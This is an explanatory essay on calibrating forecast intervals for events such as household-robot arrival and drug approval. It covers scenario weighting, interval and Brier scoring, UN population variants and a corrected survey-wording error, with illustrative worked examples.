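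Asking people to think again improves calibration much less. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave two rounds of 90% intervals, some after breaking the problem into parts or considering why their first answer might be wrong. Average hit rates were 30–34% in the first round and 31–35% in the second.

A better method is to divide all possible values into ranges and ask for the probability of each. Haran found in a series of experiments that this produced intervals with significantly higher hit rates than asking for a 90% interval directly. For an arrival date, the ranges would be periods of years, plus one for "not by the horizon".

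Forecasters with a long record can also correct their intervals afterwards. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that AI models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Adjusting the intervals based on the size of past misses raised this to 99%. But this correction requires similar questions with known answers, and nobody has hundreds of resolved forecasts about household robots.

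Without such a record, doubling the width of an interval chosen by intuition is a reasonable start. The factors in the table run from 1.3 to 2.7, although the highest come from students answering questions outside their field. The early end of an interval for an arrival date can't move back past today, so it works better to set the ends by multiplying and dividing the central waiting time. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 4 to 16 years, centred on 8, so that its ends are half and twice the central value. Doubling the width on this scale makes them a quarter and four times the central value, or 2 and 32 years.

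The interval then runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2058, instead of from the end of 2030 to the end of 2042. The forecaster should still check the new early end against the earliest feasible date. How far ahead the forecast looks also matters. In one set of Covid-19 forecasts in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 90% intervals contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead but only 38% four weeks ahead, because the errors grew faster than the intervals.

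### Why two scenarios don't make an interval

Publishing a fast and a slow scenario is one way to give a wide range, but demographers have argued for decades about ranges made this way. The United Nations publishes a medium population projection with a high and a low variant, in which women eventually have, on average, half a child more or fewer than in the medium projection. Many readers treat the two variants as the limits of what is likely. Critics object that neither has a probability, and that the gap between them is too wide for some purposes and too narrow for others.

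The range between the UN's low and high variants is too wide an interval for the world's population in 2100. In the UN's 2022 projections, the variants ran from about 7 billion to nearly 15 billion, while the 95% prediction interval ran from about 9 billion to 12.4 billion. The high variant requires the medium projection to be too low in every country for the rest of the century, but some countries will probably have more births than expected and others fewer, and these errors partly cancel.

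The two variants differ only in the birth rate, and everyone who will be over 80 in 2050 has already been born, so the gap between the variants for that age group is zero. The number of people over 80 is still uncertain, because a very good heart drug could raise it.

Defenders of the variants say they were meant to help with questions such as how many schools a country would need if birth rates stayed high, and were never meant as limits. Such questions are a good reason to publish the variants, and the UN now also publishes probabilistic projections.

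Fast and slow scenarios for robots have the same problem. Suppose a fast scenario needs five favourable conditions, each with a 20% chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all five is about 1 in 3,000. If they all depend on a single cause, such as the early arrival of powerful AI, it could be as high as 1 in 5, even though the text of the scenario could be identical.

### Combining the scenarios

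To get an interval from scenarios, a forecaster has to give each one a probability, or weight, and a distribution of dates. The overall chance of arrival by date t is then

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight of scenario i, and Fᵢ(t) is the chance of arrival by t if that scenario holds. The weights must add up to 100%.

The following example is invented. The milestone is a robot that can cook, clean and fold laundry in a home it has never seen. Each date means the start of that year, and each scenario spreads its probability evenly over its period.

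| Scenario | Weight | Period of arrival | Chance per year | Chance of arrival by end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15% | 2029 to 2032 | 5% | 15% |
| Central | 45% | 2032 to 2042 | 4.5% | 60% |
| Slow | 25% | 2042 to 2070 | 0.9% | 85% |
| Blocked | 15% | Not by 2100 | – | – |

The chance of arrival reaches 10% after two years of the fast scenario, so the 10th percentile is 2031. After 2032, it needs another 35 points to reach 50%, which takes 7.8 years at 4.5 points a year, so the median is about 2040. The chance reaches 85% in 2070 and stays there, so there is no 90th percentile before 2100. The 80% interval starts in 2031 and has no end date.

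A forecaster who leaves out the blocked scenario has to divide the other weights by 0.85 to make them add up to 100%. The 80% interval then runs from about 2031 to 2060, and the median moves to 2038. These figures apply only if the robot eventually arrives, even though they look more precise.

Averaging the scenarios' dates is also a mistake. Three of the scenarios have first and last dates, and the weighted averages of those dates are about 2034 and 2048. Under the full forecast, the robot has only a 40% chance of arriving between them. Averaging dates removes the early and late possibilities that averaging probabilities would keep. Recchia and colleagues averaged probabilities when they combined their experts' Covid-19 forecasts. They turned each person's range into a distribution, with 75% of the probability inside the range and 25% just outside it, and then averaged the distributions.

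The next table changes only the weights.

| Fast / central / slow / blocked | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 45 / 25 / 15 | 2031 | 2040 | None before 2100 |
| 30 / 30 / 25 / 15 | 2030 | 2039 | None before 2100 |
| 5 / 55 / 25 / 15 | 2033 | 2040 | None before 2100 |
| 15 / 55 / 25 / 5 | 2031 | 2038 | 2064 |
| 15 / 70 / 10 / 5 | 2031 | 2037 | 2056 |
| 15 / 75 / 5 / 5 | 2031 | 2037 | 2042 |

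Raising the fast scenario's weight from 5% to 30% moves the start of the 80% interval three years earlier and the median about one and a half years earlier. The interval has no end date before the horizon whenever the blocked scenario's weight is above 10%. Cutting that weight from 15% to 5% gives an end date of 2064, and then moving 20 points from the slow scenario to the central one makes the end date 22 years earlier. The interval's width depends mostly on the slow and blocked scenarios, although the public argument is mostly about the fast one.

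The small weights are also the hardest to estimate. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of 1 in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Weights of 5% to 15% probably depend less on how the question is asked, but a forecaster should still ask for them in more than one way.

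### Scoring an interval

Hit rates alone are a poor test, because anyone can get a perfect one by giving enormous intervals. The interval score, which Qin and Andriushchenko use to compare models, adds a charge for width:

score = width + (2/α) × miss

The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside. α is the stated chance of a miss, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each year of miss adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores if the robot arrives in 2035.

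| 80% interval | Width | Penalty for the miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 to 2036 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2028 to 2045 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 2028 to 2100 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The narrow interval missed the outcome and does much worse than the 17-year interval, which contains it. The interval that runs to 2100 does worst, even though it also contains the outcome.

The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers making the late end of the interval one year later. This always adds 1 point for width, but it removes 10 points if the robot arrives after the new end. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such a late arrival is above 10%, so the late end should be at the 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the early end at the 10th.

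In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but in the wrong places, so they contained only 68% of the answers and scored badly. GPT-5.1 had a slightly lower hit rate than GPT-5.4 but a better score, because its intervals were tighter around plausible values. The researchers applied the scoring formula to logarithms so that questions about millions would not outweigh questions about single digits. For dates, using the logarithm of the waiting time would make a five-year error count for more in a forecast for 2030 than in one for 2070.

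One result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone who gives 20 well-calibrated 80% intervals should expect about four misses, and would have eight or more only 3% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Robot milestones aren't independent, since a breakthrough in dexterity would bring many of them forward. Twenty forecasts about robots therefore give less evidence about calibration than twenty about unrelated things.

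### Scoring "never"

The interval score doesn't work for a milestone that may never happen, because there is no distance between 2045 and never. Treating never as a fixed year, such as 2100, would make the choice of that horizon matter more than the forecast. If the robot didn't arrive, the interval from 2028 to 2045 would get a score of 567 with a horizon of 2100, but 1,067 with a horizon of 2150. If the chance of never is above 10%, a later end date always improves the expected score, so the best interval would run to the horizon.

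Yes-or-no questions about fixed dates avoid the problem, because each has an answer even if the milestone never happens. A forecaster gives the chance that the milestone will have happened by 2030, by 2040 and so on. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

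The next table compares the invented robot forecast with the version that leaves out the blocked scenario.

| | Blocked scenario included | Blocked scenario left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 51% | 60% |
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 67% | 79% |
| Chance of arrival by 2100 | 85% | 100% |
| Average score if it arrives in 2035 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
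| Average score if it doesn't arrive by 2100 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A forecast that leaves out "never" scores slightly better if the robot arrives in 2035, but loses more than three times that gain if the robot never arrives. The dates also let people score the first question in 2030, while an interval that ends in 2060 may stay unsettled for decades.

People seem to handle yes-or-no questions fairly well with practice. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants and hundreds of events, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. But the trial leaders in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* also answered yes-or-no questions, and their average score for on-time closure was 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

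### Are wide intervals useless?

A manager who asks when to expect household robots could reasonably object to the answer "some time between 2031 and the next century." Two dates so far apart, with nothing in between, give very little help. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, because a forecaster can achieve it knowing only the historical average.

But the invented forecast contains more than its two ends. It rules out arrival before 2029, gives even odds of arrival by about 2040 and puts a quarter of the probability between 2031 and 2037. These details help with decisions that couldn't be made from the 2040 date alone. A company that needs only a 25% chance before it starts preparing has a date, early 2034. A care home that would have to rebuild its corridors for robots can see that arrival is less likely than not in the next decade, and lease a few machines instead.

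A narrower interval would help readers more only if it were justified. Forecasters can sometimes justify one by collecting better evidence or choosing a narrower milestone. For example, it is much easier to forecast when robots will fold towels in a laundry than when they will do every chore in an unfamiliar home. If forecasters do neither, a narrower interval understates the uncertainty and leaves readers to deal with it.

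According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people in an early experiment found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. But when asked which statement they would be more sceptical about, people also chose the precise one. In later studies of weather and climate forecasts, people trusted ranges more than single numbers. Readers may accept a range more easily when they already expect the subject to be unpredictable, and they probably expect that of robots after so many missed dates for driverless cars.

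### When a percentage isn't a probability

Readers can misinterpret the number in a forecast, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although 23% was the average forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

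Bouchard compared this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who thought 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of it.

The two numbers can differ in the other direction too. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The median share is 10%, because the low result is much more likely. Neither share equals the 20% chance of rapid progress. The best answer is 26% if the survey rewards small squared errors, as this one did, and 10% if it rewards small absolute errors.

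The wording lets the institute count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, even if people disagree about which scenario came true. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the question on those grounds and said it was only one of many in the survey. Murphy also agreed that the results should have mentioned that panelists were choosing the best match out of three.

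The survey offered no option for "none of these". Even its slow scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard considered this far too much progress for the lowest option. Murphy replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A panelist who expected AI to stagnate would still have had to predict votes for the three scenarios.

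Bouchard published the first criticism on 14 November 2025 and raised the vote-share problem within a week. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and its public summary, with what Bouchard describes as important help from titotal. The new wording says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the answers correctly, but the institute can't recover the experts' probabilities because the survey didn't collect them. The institute could have asked for the probability that more panelists would choose "rapid" than any other scenario, which it could still have scored.

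### A model statement for a robot and a drug

A complete forecast should state what would count as success, what the forecaster assumed and when to check the outcome. The two statements below are examples with illustrative numbers. The numbers in the robot forecast come from the invented weights.

The drug is rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for lung scarring. The statement gives it a 45% overall chance of approval, between the earlier estimates of 36% and 52%. It keeps the earlier timing assumptions and adds a 10% chance of approval by the end of 2029 if the drug succeeds.

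Neither forecast is conditional on powerful AI arriving, but a forecaster can add one that is. Suppose that if powerful AI arrived by 2030, the scenario weights for the robot would be 35% fast, 45% central, 15% slow and 5% blocked. The median would move from 2040 to 2035, and the 80% interval would run from about 2030 to 2061. The forecaster should state this conditional forecast separately, with the condition in the same sentence as the dates.

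| | Household robot | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A company sells or rents to the US public a robot that cooks simple meals, cleans the kitchen and folds laundry. In 50 homes chosen by an independent tester, it completes 95% of these tasks over 30 days, with at most one call for human help a day | A national regulator or the European Commission grants full approval for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis |
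| Date of forecast and horizon | December 2026; start of 2100 | December 2026; end of 2035 |
| Condition | None; the weights allow for powerful AI arriving early, late or never | None; the forecast includes the chance that the trial fails |
| Percentiles | 10% by 2031, 25% by early 2034, 50% by late 2039, 75% by late 2058; no 90th percentile | 10% by spring 2030, 25% by spring 2031; no median |
| Chance of never | 15% not by the horizon | 55% not by the horizon |
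| Limits assumed | At least two years to finish the design, run the test and build the first machines; no approval needed before sale, except in the blocked scenario | The phase 3 trial runs its full course; regulators accept one large trial; final review takes 10 to 12 months |
| Evidence for an earlier date or a higher chance | A successful month-long test in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2028 would move 10 points from slow to central, and the median to 2038 | A clearly positive phase 3 result would raise the chance of approval to about 90% |
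| Evidence for a later date or a lower chance | Success rates that stall because of missed grasps would move 10 points from central to slow, and the median to 2042 | A failed trial would cut the chance to nearly zero; a demand for a second large trial could add about four years |
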